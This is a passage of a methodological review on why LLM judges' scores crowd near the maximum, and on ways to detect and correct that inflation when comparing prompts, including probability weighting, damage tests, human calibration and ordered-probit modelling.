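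The judge may be partly responsible for the crowded scores. The teachers' scores for active learning differed between systems (p = 0.014), while the judge gave every lesson the maximum of 3. This is weak evidence, because *Enabling Multi-Agent Systems as Learning Designers* reports almost no agreement among the teachers (overall kappa of −0.016), although crowded ratings can also lower kappa. The teachers' comments call for some caution too, because the researchers who summarised them had also built the systems and quoted teachers instead of counting how many held each view.

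### Separating systems when most ratings are 5

Systems can still be compared when many of their scores are at the maximum. In *ConVAWG*, Lyu, Tan and colleagues (2026) present a system that writes synthetic chats depicting the abuse of women and girls, for research on detecting such abuse. They compared it with eight other systems, starting each from the same 50 personas, and had four LLM judges rate the results from 1 to 5 on six criteria. Of the 171,155 ratings, 57.5% were exactly 5 and 89.3% were at least 4. For ConVAWG's chats, the shares were 75.1% and 98.3%.

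The researchers first averaged the ratings for each system and persona. There were about 380 ratings for each combination, so the averages could differ by far less than one mark. They then ranked the nine systems separately for each persona and used a Friedman test to check whether the same systems kept coming out ahead. The result converts to a measure of consistency called Kendall's W, which is 0 if the rankings have nothing in common and 1 if they are identical. With n personas and k systems,

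W = χ² / (n(k − 1)) = 325.8 / (50 × 8) ≈ 0.81,

so the systems came out in much the same order for most personas.

The Wilcoxon signed-rank test compared ConVAWG with each rival. It takes the difference between two systems' scores for each persona, ranks the differences by size, and compares the total rank of those favouring one system with the total for the other. ConVAWG led all eight rivals on the overall average (p < 0.0001 after correction for multiple tests). Its lead over GPT-5.2, prompted directly, was only 0.07 points, with a 95% interval from 0.04 to 0.10. Pairing scores by persona helps to detect a lead that small because a persona that is hard for every system lowers both scores, so its difficulty cancels out in the difference.

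These tests can't recover a difference if both systems score 5 every time. The judges gave GPT-5.2 an average of 5.00 and ConVAWG 4.99 for fidelity to the way such crimes unfold. People who rated ten scenarios from each system gave averages of 3.80 for GPT-5.2 and 4.75 for ConVAWG.

Another criterion was how well the chats followed the planned scenario. The judges scored GPT-5.2 higher (4.83 to 4.53), but people scored it lower (4.30 to 4.50). Lyu and colleagues suggest that GPT-5.2's compact chats stay close to the scenario summary, which leaves fewer chances for inconsistency. If so, the judges scored GPT-5.2 higher because it attempted less, much as Peng's judge may have given higher scores to answers to simple prompts. However, the comparison used only ten scenarios, and ConVAWG's developers designed it.

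An earlier check, which used only ConVAWG's chats, had not revealed the problem. People and judges both scored those chats highly, and the four judges' agreement with human raters on crime fidelity was between 0.95 and 0.99, where 1 is perfect. The check couldn't show whether the judges would notice faults in another system's chats.

### Longer scales break ties, often the wrong way

Ties are a serious problem when an experiment has only one rating per answer. Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, took 5,000 prompts, each with two answers, one of which GPT-4 had preferred. Twelve judges rated every answer ten times on a 1–5 scale and ten times on a 1–10 scale, at temperature 0.7. The most consistent judges gave their most common rating only 70–80% of the time, and the least consistent only 40–50%.

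The next table averages the published results over the twelve judges. "Correct" here means agreeing with GPT-4's preference.

| Scale | Correct order | Tie | Wrong order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | 33.8% | 53.2% | 13.0% |
| 1 to 10 | 43.2% | 35.6% | 21.2% |

On the shorter scale, more than half of the pairs tied. The longer scale removed about a third of the ties, but correct orders rose by 9.4 percentage points and wrong orders by 8.2, which is only slightly better than breaking those ties at random. If all remaining ties are broken at random, the judges choose GPT-4's preferred answer 60.4% of the time on the shorter scale and 61.0% on the longer one.

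Stronger judges gained more from the longer scale. For the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3, correct orderings rose by 11.1 points and wrong ones by 4.3, while for the smaller InternLM2.5 they rose by 17.4 and 17.8. In a wider test on ten sets of paired answers, the longer scale raised the average accuracy of seven judges by one to three points.

The 10-point scale might do better with a corrected prompt. The printed version describes ten levels but tells the judge to write a whole number between 1 and 5. If the researchers used that version, the contradiction may have confused some judges.

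Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Same Judgment, Different Scores*, tested the choice of numbers more directly. GPT-5-mini wrote answers for a range of benchmarks and then graded the same answers on 13 different scales. The researchers converted all the scores to a range from 0 to 100. Here are the averages for five of the scales on three benchmarks:

| Scale | Arena-Hard (open requests) | IFEval (explicit instructions) | MATH-500 |
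|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 5 | 97.4 | 83.2 | 86.5 |
| 0 to 10 | 93.3 | 81.4 | 86.8 |
| 0 to 100 | 93.3 | 82.5 | 87.8 |
| 0 to 1000 | 93.9 | 80.8 | 87.4 |
| 0.3 to 0.7 | 88.3 | 77.2 | 85.2 |

On Arena-Hard, replacing the 0 to 5 scale with 0 to 10 increased the headroom from 2.6 to 6.7 points. Some answers that would earn a 9 out of 10 presumably get a 5 out of 5 because the shorter scale has no score between 4 and 5. Extending the scale to 100 or 1000 added no more headroom. The scale from 1 to 100 that Peng suggests might therefore relieve some of the crowding in his third study, but a scale from 1 to 10 might do as much. Extra headroom is useful only if better answers get the higher scores, which these averages can't show.

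Individual scores changed more than the averages. Across the twelve alternative scales, 14.2% of scores differed from the 0 to 5 result by more than 10 points out of 100. Rounding alone shouldn't cause this if the judge gives whole numbers from 0 to 5, because it would move a score by at most 10 points. Some of the change probably comes from ordinary variation between runs. The rate was 20.7% for a writing benchmark and averaged 11.8% for tasks with checkable answers, so essays and reports like those Peng used are probably among the material more sensitive to the choice of scale.

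Odd ranges can distort scores. In another test by Kim and colleagues, a scale from 6.2 to 7.2 moved 81.5% of scores by more than 10 points, probably because judges tend to give round numbers. A judge that gives an excellent answer a 7 on this scale awards it only 80% of the available marks. On a scale from 1.3 to 2.04, where 2 is close to the top, only 12.1% of scores moved that far.

Few researchers would choose such a range, but the results show the risk of comparing percentages from experiments with different scales. The same change of scale lowered the average on Arena-Hard and slightly raised it on MATH-500, so no single conversion would make the scores comparable.

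### A finer score from the judge's probabilities

A judge's written score leaves out much of what the model computes. A language model writes in small pieces called tokens and gives every possible next token a probability. When a judge is about to write its score, those probabilities show how close it came to writing a different one. A probability-weighted score uses all of them:

score = Σ i × P(i),

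where i runs over the scores on the scale and P(i) is the probability of writing i.

Take two reports for the owner of the bicycle shop, one a polished report for investors and the other a plainer guide to which bicycles to stock. The judge has only the short prompt and grades general quality. These probabilities are invented:

| Report | P(5) | P(4) | P(3) | Most likely score | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
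| For investors | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 5 | 4.65 |
| Stocking guide | 0.52 | 0.38 | 0.10 | 5 | 4.42 |

The weighted score for the investors' report is 5 × 0.70 + 4 × 0.25 + 3 × 0.05 = 4.65. A judge that always writes its most likely score would give both reports a 5, so the weighting turns a tie into a difference of 0.23.

Averaging repeated ratings estimates the same number less efficiently. If a researcher draws ten ratings of each report with these probabilities, the investors' report gets the higher average only about three times in four. That rises to about 98% of the time with 64 ratings of each, as in the mathematics experiment. The weighted score takes one run and gives the same result each time, but the researcher needs access to the judge's probabilities.

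Girrbach and colleagues compared this method with ordinary written scores on the ten sets of paired answers. They also tried asking the judge whether an answer was good and using the probability of "yes" as the score. The table gives average accuracy, with ties between written scores broken at random:

| Judge | Written score, 1 to 5 | Written score, 1 to 10 | Probability-weighted | Probability of "yes" |
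|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 72% | 74% | 80% | 76% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 73% | 76% | 80% | 75% |
| Selene-1 70B | 75% | 78% | 82% | 74% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 73% | 76% | 71% | 80% |
| Qwen3 14B | 72% | 74% | 64% | 78% |
| Qwen3 32B | 72% | 75% | 57% | 80% |

Weighting raised accuracy by four to six points over the 10-point written score for Phi-4, Llama and Selene, but made all three Qwen judges worse. The researchers write that weighted and yes-or-no scores "consistently match or exceed" the written score, even though the Qwen results contradict this for weighting. A seventh judge, Prometheus, did not follow the new instructions and produced no usable weighted scores.

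The researchers attribute Qwen's results to poorly calibrated probabilities. Another possible cause is that Qwen models split numbers into single digits, so a 10 begins with the same token as a 1. If a judge is equally likely to write 9 or 10, its weighted score should be 9.5, but a calculation based only on the first token would average 9 and 1 to get 5. This would explain why the Qwen judges did well with "yes" and badly with numbers, though the experiment doesn't test it. A scale from 1 to 5 avoids the problem because every score is a single digit.

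Even for the judges that improved, some of the gain may come from a change in instructions rather than from the weighting. For written scores, the judges were told to give detailed feedback before the score. For weighted scores, they were addressed as a "strict evaluator" and told to give only a number. Comparing the weighted score with the most likely whole number from the same prompt would separate the two effects.

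How much weighting helps also depends on how the scores are used. When Girrbach and colleagues correlated scores with existing ratings from people or GPT-4, weighting made almost no difference. Phi-4 stayed at 0.59, Llama went from 0.61 to 0.60, and Selene went from 0.63 to 0.64. Weighting helped more when the judges ranked 22 models' answers to the same prompt. Llama's rank correlation with GPT-5-mini's ranking rose from 0.30 to 0.45, and Selene's rose from 0.40 to 0.48. This is roughly what one would expect if weighting helps mainly by breaking ties between similar answers.

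A third method uses the judge's internal state, the long list of numbers that the model computes before it writes a score. The researchers fitted a linear probe, a simple formula that combines these numbers to predict whether an answer is good. The probe raised Prometheus from 66% to 73% on the paired answers and Qwen3 14B from 74% to 78%, so these judges' internal states contained information missing from their written scores.

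A probe needs examples labelled good or bad, and it can learn a flaw in the labels. In one version, the researchers labelled answers from strong models good and answers from weak models bad. A probe could do well on those examples partly by recognising how strong models write.

All of these methods still have a maximum score. A judge that assigns a 99% probability to a 5 and 1% to a 4 gives a weighted score of 4.99, and the "yes" probabilities were mostly close to 0 or 1. The researchers argue that shifting and stretching the scores can solve this. Stretching makes small differences easier to see on a graph, but it enlarges the random variation by the same factor. Cohen's d and the order of the answers don't change.

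### More detail in the rubric helps only sometimes

The evidence on better rubrics is mixed. In the exam-grading study described earlier, *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, judges inflated scores less when they had the rubric, and nearly all of the rubric's effect came from the official answer.

Changing the general instructions had much less effect in the mathematics experiment. Son and colleagues repeated the scoring with a 0 to 7 prompt designed for grading proofs and with another for judging only whether a solution was correct. For the two GPT-OSS judges, the prompts changed the scores but barely changed the rankings, which had correlations between 0.91 and 0.96 across the three prompts. The researchers ran this check only on these judges, which already used most of the scale, so it can't show whether another prompt would have spread out Qwen's scores.

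In the lesson study, scores crowded closer to the maximum on the longer rubric. The short rubric used four published criteria, and the long one used 17 that the researchers wrote, covering matters such as prior knowledge, feedback and accessibility. The judge's average totals ran from 9.9 to 10.6 out of 11 on the short rubric and from 65.5 to 67.8 on the long one, whose maximum appears to be 68, at four points per criterion. If so, the averages were 4% to 10% below the maximum on the short rubric and less than 4% below it on the long one. All 120 lessons got full marks on the long rubric's four criteria for clear goals and alignment.

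These findings fit the earlier suggestion that being given a correct answer helps judges more than longer descriptions of good work do. The seventeen general criteria for a good lesson mostly describe good work, and a fluent lesson plan can meet nearly all of them. This explanation remains tentative because the three studies cover very different tasks.

### A finer score can still measure the wrong thing

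In the bicycle example, the weighted score broke the tie in favour of the investors' report, although the owner needed the stocking guide. Averaging 64 ratings or testing the difference with paired ranks would only make the wrong order look more certain. Probabilities also can't separate answers on a criterion that every answer meets trivially. If a prompt sets no constraints, a judge should be almost sure that the answer obeyed them all, so the weighted score will be close to 5 for every answer.

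A wide spread of scores doesn't guarantee accurate ranking either, as the mathematics experiment shows. GPT-OSS-120B used much of the scale, but it scored the expert's correct solution above the average wrong one only 48.6% of the time, counting ties as half. The figure for Qwen3-235B was 67.1%, even though its scores clustered near 10. Son and colleagues suggest that judges put too much weight on length and conventional formatting, while experts often wrote tersely.

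Their own method instead gives a model the problem and a proposed solution, then asks it to solve a closely related problem whose answer is known. The proposed solution's score is the share of attempts that succeed, on the theory that the model can reuse the method from a correct solution. With GPT-OSS-120B as the solver, the expert's solution outscored the average wrong one 82.9% of the time, and correct solutions outranked wrong ones in 79.6% of pairs, up from 71.4%. On easier contest problems, an ordinary judge did better, probably because the model could often solve the related problem without help.

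We could test the bicycle reports in a similar way by having someone draw up the shop's spring order from each one. The investors' report would probably do badly, however well it was written.

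## What the cases share, and how to check a comparison for inflation

Scores crowded near the top in eight experiments, for several different reasons. Peng ran the first four:

| Experiment | Where scores crowded | Likely cause | What the scores hid | What revealed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple and structured prompts, Chinese | Simple prompts | Vacuous marks, and probably a smaller task to complete | Answers written for the wrong purpose | A separate goal alignment score |
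| The same prompts in three languages | Simple prompts, except in English | The same | Whether the models agreed | Dividing each spread by its limit |
| Claude, GPT-4o and Gemini | Expanded 5W3H, CO-STAR and RISEN prompts | One coarse score from a lenient judge | Differences between the schemes | Counting the points lost |
| Deleted headings | All prompts | One overall score, perhaps given without the full prompt | Missing content | A mark for each heading |
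| Judges in 27 languages | Human-written references | Good material | Effects of the judge's instructions | Scoring weaker texts |
| Research mathematics | Two of four judges | Lenient judges | Which solutions were correct | Averaging 64 runs |
| Lesson plans | All systems | A rubric with no criterion for originality | How much editing the lessons needed | Teachers' comments |
| Synthetic chats about abuse | Most systems | Lenient judges | Faults in a rival system's chats | Human ratings |

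The cases differ most importantly in which prompts produced scores at the ceiling. In the Chinese and Japanese composites, the simple prompts did. In the experiment with Claude, GPT-4o and Gemini, three kinds of detailed prompt did, and the deletion experiment had only detailed prompts. A short prompt is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for scores to crowd near the ceiling.

A ceiling usually shrinks the lead of the higher-scoring condition. With Claude, GPT-4o and Gemini, the detailed prompts' true lead over the simple one may therefore be larger than measured, while the simple prompts' lead in Chinese probably has a cause other than a ceiling.

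### Count the scores before averaging them

The cheapest check uses scores the experimenter already has. Li and colleagues report how many answers got each score, as a measure of a judge's scoring tendency. For goal alignment in Chinese, just one set of counts fits the mean, standard deviation and number of 3s that Peng reports for each of these two conditions:

| Goal alignment | Simple prompt | Structured prompt |
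|---|---|---|
| 5 | 103 (57%) | 114 (63%) |
| 4 | 36 (20%) | 61 (34%) |
| 3 | 41 (23%) | 5 (3%) |
| 2 or 1 | 0 | 0 |

More than half of the answers in each condition scored 5, and the difference of six percentage points between those shares could be chance. The structured prompt's higher average (4.61 versus 4.34) comes mostly from having far fewer 3s, which can't be seen from the averages alone.

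If the counts are right, no answer to a simple prompt scored 2, but Peng reports that one such answer, the essay on penalties, did. Either that example or the published summary must be wrong.

Reporting each criterion separately shows where a lead comes from. For example, it showed that a third of the simple prompt's composite lead came from constraint adherence. Scoring each criterion in a separate call to the judge helps limit the halo effect. But neither the counts nor the separate averages can show whether the answers deserved their 5s.

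### Leave out criteria that have nothing to apply to

*When Empathy Misses the Goal* (2026), a benchmark for language models' advice, scores responses from 0 to 3 on whether they recognise hard constraints and take them into account, and marks this criterion "N/A" when a scenario has none. A prompting experiment can do the same for tasks without constraints, then drop the criterion for those tasks from every condition.

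The experimenter should decide whether "N/A" applies to each task before seeing any answers, because some short prompts do state a requirement. If the judge decides instead, it may use "N/A" when a task is difficult to mark.

This check removes vacuous scores but not other kinds of inflation. Peng's simple prompts kept most of their lead when constraint adherence was left out of the score, so this check alone would have changed little.

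### Score every answer against one specification

In his first study, Peng recommends defining a "gold intent document" for each task in future experiments before anyone writes the prompts. The judge would then compare every answer with that document, whichever prompt produced it. Yang and colleagues' fixed lists work similarly, although a list for a whole task can't include what one particular user wants.

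For the bicycle-shop owner, the specification might say that she has to choose stock before spring, that most of her customers commute, and that she can spend a certain amount. Suppose an experimenter collects many such cases, gets answers to a simple and a detailed prompt for each, and has a judge score every answer twice. These averages are invented:

| | Judged against the short request | Judged against the full specification |
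|---|---|---|
| Answers to the simple prompt | 4.9 | 3.6 |
| Answers to the detailed prompt | 4.8 | 4.5 |

In the usual comparison, each answer is scored against its own prompt, so the 4.9 in the top left is compared with the 4.5 in the bottom right, and the simple prompt appears to win by 0.4. When both answers are scored against the full specification, the detailed prompt wins by 0.9.

The earlier split into an answer effect and a reference effect explains the reversal:

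4.5 − 4.9 = (4.5 − 3.6) + (3.6 − 4.9) = 0.9 − 1.3 = −0.4.

The detailed prompt's answers score 0.9 points higher than the simple prompt's when both are graded against the user's specification. The usual comparison doesn't grade the simple prompt's answers against that specification, which raises their score by 1.3 points. Changing the reference lowers the score of the detailed prompt's answers by only 0.3 points.

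The same −0.4 can also be split as (4.8 − 4.9) + (4.5 − 4.8) = −0.1 − 0.3. This split compares the answers when both are judged against the short request, where the simple prompt is ahead by 0.1. Both splits are arithmetically correct, but they are useful for different questions. The short request is the right reference for checking whether extra detail made the answers worse at the basic task. The detail apparently did little harm here, though both scores are so close to 5 that the judge could easily have missed some harm.

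The experiment holds the model fixed and judges every answer against the full specification to compare prompts. This would be an unfair way to grade the model, because it would fault the model for wishes it never saw. A model that receives only "write a report on the market for electric bicycles" and writes a good one has done what it was told. But if the owner still doesn't know which bicycles to order, the short prompt served her badly, and the 3.6 measures the prompt's value to her. To measure how well the model follows instructions, the experimenter should judge each answer by the prompt the model received, and should not use the result to say which prompt helps users more.

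The objection is stronger when the specification is padded. If it demands 2,000 words and a table that the owner doesn't care about, the simple prompt unfairly loses points for missing them. Users should therefore write the specifications themselves and, before reading any answers, say which unmet items would make them reject an answer.

The detailed prompts should also not simply copy the specification. A prompt that contains the whole specification will almost certainly score higher against it, so only the size of its lead would be informative. A proper test of the prompting method would have another person, or a program that expands short requests, write the detailed prompt from what the user would normally say. That person or program may guess the wrong audience, in which case the detailed prompt could score lower.

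Scoring responses against a common specification can reveal errors caused by giving the judge different references, but not wishes that the user left out. People often discover what they want by reading a first attempt. The scores also don't include the time it takes to write a detailed prompt, which the user would have to weigh against the 0.9.

### Compare spreads and gains with the headroom

In his third study, Peng reports that the standard deviation across Claude, GPT-4o and Gemini in Japanese fell 29-fold, from 0.732 with simple prompts to 0.025 with CO-STAR. By the limit derived at the start, the standard deviation of three averages could be at most 0.789 with simple prompts and 0.048 with CO-STAR. The observed values are 93% and 52% of those limits, so most of the fall comes from the loss of headroom.

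Some of the fall may still be real. Under the simple prompts, Gemini accounted for 78 of the 82 points lost, a clear difference between models. Under CO-STAR, the three models lost only five points in 180 answers (three by GPT-4o and two by Gemini), too few to show whether the models differed.

When comparing gains, an experimenter can report the share of lost points that each model recovered, along with the number of points. Readers can then see when a large percentage is based on only two or three answers.

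Significance tests don't remove the problem. Mehrabi and colleagues chose not to test differences between pairs of judging strategies because ceiling effects had compressed the scores. They write that these effects would have produced too many significant results.

Checking the headroom detects false agreement and misleading comparisons of gains. It can't recover differences that the ceiling has already removed.

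### Repeat the comparison within each language

The experimenter should subtract one prompt's average from the other's within each language, then compare these differences between languages. This removes any fixed bonus a judge gives a language, as long as the scores stay below the ceiling. The comparison also shows when an effect depends on one language. For example, the structured prompt's lead on business tasks appeared in Chinese but not in English or Japanese.

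The bonus can be larger than most effects of prompting. Zhou and colleagues found that average scores from Qwen3-32B, a newer judge that reasons before answering, differed by up to 1.28 points between languages on safety questions for answers with the same content. An experimenter who pooled the languages could easily mistake part of this difference for an effect of the prompt if the mix of languages differed between conditions.

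One judge may not be enough, especially in languages with little training text. For each judge, Mehrabi and colleagues ranked their judging strategies by the scores that judge gave on translation tasks. The rankings from different judges had an average correlation of 0.46 in high-resource languages and 0.04 in low-resource ones.

Chung and Freienthal generated matched dialogues in three related languages. Judges' scores for grammar and fluency stayed stable across the languages, but their scores for coherence did not. An overall average could hide this difference, so the experimenter should also keep the criteria separate within each language. Stable scores don't show that a judge is accurate, because it could make the same errors in every language.

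Comparing within languages also can't show whether a prompting method is worse or its prompts were translated less well. Someone fluent in the language has to read the prompts to find out.

### Damage some answers on purpose

If a judge gives nearly every answer a 5, the experimenter can add faults to the answers and test whether the judge detects them. *Finding Blind Spots in Evaluator LLMs with Interpretable Checklists* (2024) introduced a framework called FBI, which the survey of such tests in *MAWILE* (2026) describes as inserting known faults into answers and checking whether judges detect them. The experimenter knows which version is worse without asking anyone, because the damaged answer is a copy of the original with something removed or spoiled.

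*BabelJudge* (2026) uses five kinds of damage, intended to work in many languages:

- cutting sentences from the end, to test whether the judge notices missing information
- shuffling the sentences, to test its sensitivity to coherence
- changing numbers, to test whether it checks facts
- removing names, to test whether it checks for completeness
- repeating sentences, to test whether it rewards length

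Padding is a useful test because it makes the answer longer and worse, so a judge that prefers the padded version is rewarding length.

Some of these methods would need changes for Peng's materials. *BabelJudge* finds names partly by their capital letters and splits text at spaces, but Chinese and Japanese have no capital letters and normally put no spaces between words. If the program removed nothing as a result, the judge would seem unable to detect missing names.

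None of the five kinds of damage reproduces the most important fault when prompts leave out the purpose, which is writing for the wrong reader. The investors' report is complete, coherent and accurate, and has only this fault. The experimenter could test for it by rewriting the recommendations in a good stocking guide for investors, keeping the length and style the same. A judge that has the owner's specification should then give a much lower score. If it doesn't, the specification isn't affecting the score.

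The experimenter should damage answers from both conditions in the same way, for example by removing the budget from every answer. If the judge then lowers scores only for answers to prompts that mentioned a budget, it is applying different standards to the two prompts, which is direct evidence of unequal inflation.

The amount of damage also matters, because an answer that is far better than a 5 requires can lose a little quality and still earn a 5. An unchanged score may therefore reflect the ceiling rather than the judge's failure to detect the damage. The experimenter can cut 10%, 20% and then 40% of the sentences to find where scores start to fall. If scores stay at 5 until 40% of the sentences are gone, they probably wouldn't reflect smaller differences between the prompts either.

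Li and colleagues used another method to get answers at different quality levels. They had one model write answers meant to deserve each score from 1 to 4, and a second model check that each answer matched the rubric's description of its score. They used these as reference answers for a judge, but a judge could also grade them to test whether its scores rise with the intended scores.

A judge's score also shouldn't change when an edit is harmless. *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026) combines edits that should change the verdict with paraphrases and layout changes that should not. Without the harmless edits, a judge that marked down every edited answer would pass. If a judge lowers the scores of 80% of damaged answers and 70% of harmlessly reformatted ones, it is mostly reacting to the editing.

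A change intended as a fault doesn't always make a text worse. For example, shuffling the sentences in a list of tourist attractions may make no difference to a reader. *MAWILE* therefore specifies, for each kind of change, where it applies, how it should affect the verdict and how to validate it.

Reading the judge's written reasons can also reveal errors that its score doesn't fully reflect. *Seeing Isn't Believing* (2026) tested judges that handle images as well as text and found that they often pointed out an error in their explanation but didn't lower the score enough. This happened more when they scored one answer at a time than when they compared two. Since the judge has already detected the error in such cases, a rubric with a set deduction for each kind of error may help more than a stronger judge would.

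Damage tests detect a judge that overlooks faults or treats the conditions unequally. They cover only the faults the experimenter thought of, and passing them doesn't show that the judge ranks undamaged answers correctly.

### Have people rate a random sample

Human ratings can reveal an error that affects all the judge's scores, as long as the raters have the same specification and don't know which prompt produced each answer. The experimenter should choose the answers to be rated at random within each condition. In the deletion experiment, Peng chose answers partly by the judge's scores, which distorted the correlations he was trying to measure.

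The most useful result is the difference between two gaps:

(judge − people, simple prompt) − (judge − people, detailed prompt).

Suppose the judge gives the simple prompt's answers 4.9 and people give them 3.7, while the detailed prompt's answers get 4.5 from the judge and 4.2 from people. The judge's score is 1.2 points above people's for the simple prompt and 0.3 above for the detailed one, so the judge inflates the simple prompt's score by 0.9 points more than the detailed prompt's.

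If the gap between the judge's and people's scores has a standard deviation of one point, the experimenter needs about 85 answers per condition to estimate the difference between the gaps to within 0.3 points, with 95% confidence. A sample of that size can still miss rare failures. If 1% of answers contain a serious fault, 85 random answers will include no faulty ones about 43% of the time.

When the question is whether each answer passes or fails, a small set of human verdicts can also correct a large set of verdicts from the judge. Let θ be the true share of answers that fail, t the share of failing answers that the judge catches, and f the share of good answers that it wrongly fails. The judge then fails a share q of all the answers:

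q = tθ + f(1 − θ), which gives θ = (q − f) / (t − f).

Here is an invented case in which the judge catches faults more easily when the prompt lists what to check:

| | Judge's failure rate, q | Failures caught, t | Good answers failed, f | True failure rate, θ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple prompt | 20% | 60% | 5% | 27% |
| Detailed prompt | 22% | 90% | 5% | 20% |

The judge fails more answers to the detailed prompt, although answers to the simple prompt actually fail more often. An experimenter who estimated t and f once for both conditions together would miss this.

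With few human verdicts, the estimates of t and f are unreliable and the correction can be badly wrong. In *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) estimate t, f and the failure rate together, restricting t and f to ranges that the human verdicts make plausible. These ranges are wider when there are fewer verdicts. The squared error of the estimated failure rate was up to about 9% lower than with comparable methods. A version that let the judge's reliability vary with its confidence lowered the error by up to about 30% relative to the best alternative, and the gains were largest when human verdicts were scarce. Shen and colleagues did not compare prompts, but an experimenter could similarly estimate the judge's reliability for each prompt condition separately.

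The correction assumes that the human verdicts are right. Peng's two raters barely agreed on goal alignment, so correcting a judge to match one rater would have given different results from correcting it to match the other. Raters also aren't the user, so the person who wrote the specification should rate at least part of the sample.

### Break the remaining ties, or model the scores as ordered categories

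If many answers still score 5, the experimenter can show the judge two answers to the same task, with the specification, and ask which is better. This can separate two answers that would both get full marks. But in *Seeing Isn't Believing*, harmless changes affected pairwise comparison the most, while scoring single answers was the most stable method. The experimenter should therefore present each pair in both orders and allow ties.

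Pairwise choices also don't show whether either answer is good enough. Zhou and colleagues give an example with the question "Why does free speech lead to hate speech?" In both English and Ukrainian, a reward model correctly ranked an answer that challenged the premise above one that accepted it. But it scored the worse answer −4.51 in English and +3.57 in Ukrainian, so only the Ukrainian version passed a common threshold.

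The alternative is to keep the scores but stop treating them as evenly spaced numbers. Liddell and Kruschke recommend an ordered-probit model, which assumes that each answer has a hidden quality and that the judge gives it the score for the range in which that quality falls. If the qualities in a condition follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the share of answers with score k or lower is

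Φ((cₖ − μ) / σ),

where cₖ is the border between scores k and k + 1. The borders are the same for every condition and need not be evenly spaced.

The counts of Peng's goal alignment scores are enough to fit this model. Set μ to 0 and σ to 1 for the simple prompt. Since 22.8% of its answers scored 3 or lower and 42.8% scored 4 or lower, the borders lie at −0.75 and −0.18. For the structured prompt the shares are 2.8% and 36.7%, which correspond to −1.91 and −0.34 on the standard normal curve. Its mean and standard deviation must therefore satisfy

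μ − 1.91σ = −0.75 and μ − 0.34σ = −0.18,

which gives σ ≈ 0.36 and μ ≈ −0.06.

Under this model, the two prompts' answers were about equally good on average, but the structured prompt's answers varied much less in quality. In the ordinary averages, the structured prompt scored 0.26 higher. The results differ because the model assumes that the simple prompt produced more outstanding answers, whose extra quality the ceiling hid.

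That assumption comes from the symmetry of the normal curve, because no score above 5 exists to confirm it. If the two conditions had equal spreads, the structured prompt would do better, but that version fits poorly because it would need a shift of 1.17 to explain the drop in 3s and only 0.16 to explain the rise in 5s. The fit also depends heavily on the five 3s under the structured prompt and, like Peng's tests, treats all the answers as independent.

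The check for stochastic dominance that Schnuerch and colleagues recommend requires no such assumption. The structured prompt has a smaller share of answers at or below 3 and also at or below 4, so its average is higher whatever the spacing between the five scores. This result applies only to the scores the judge gave and doesn't measure differences in quality above the ceiling.

Fitting an ordered model shows whether a conclusion depends on treating a 4 as exactly halfway between a 3 and a 5. It can't correct a score that the judge based on the wrong reference, so the experimenter still needs a common specification first.
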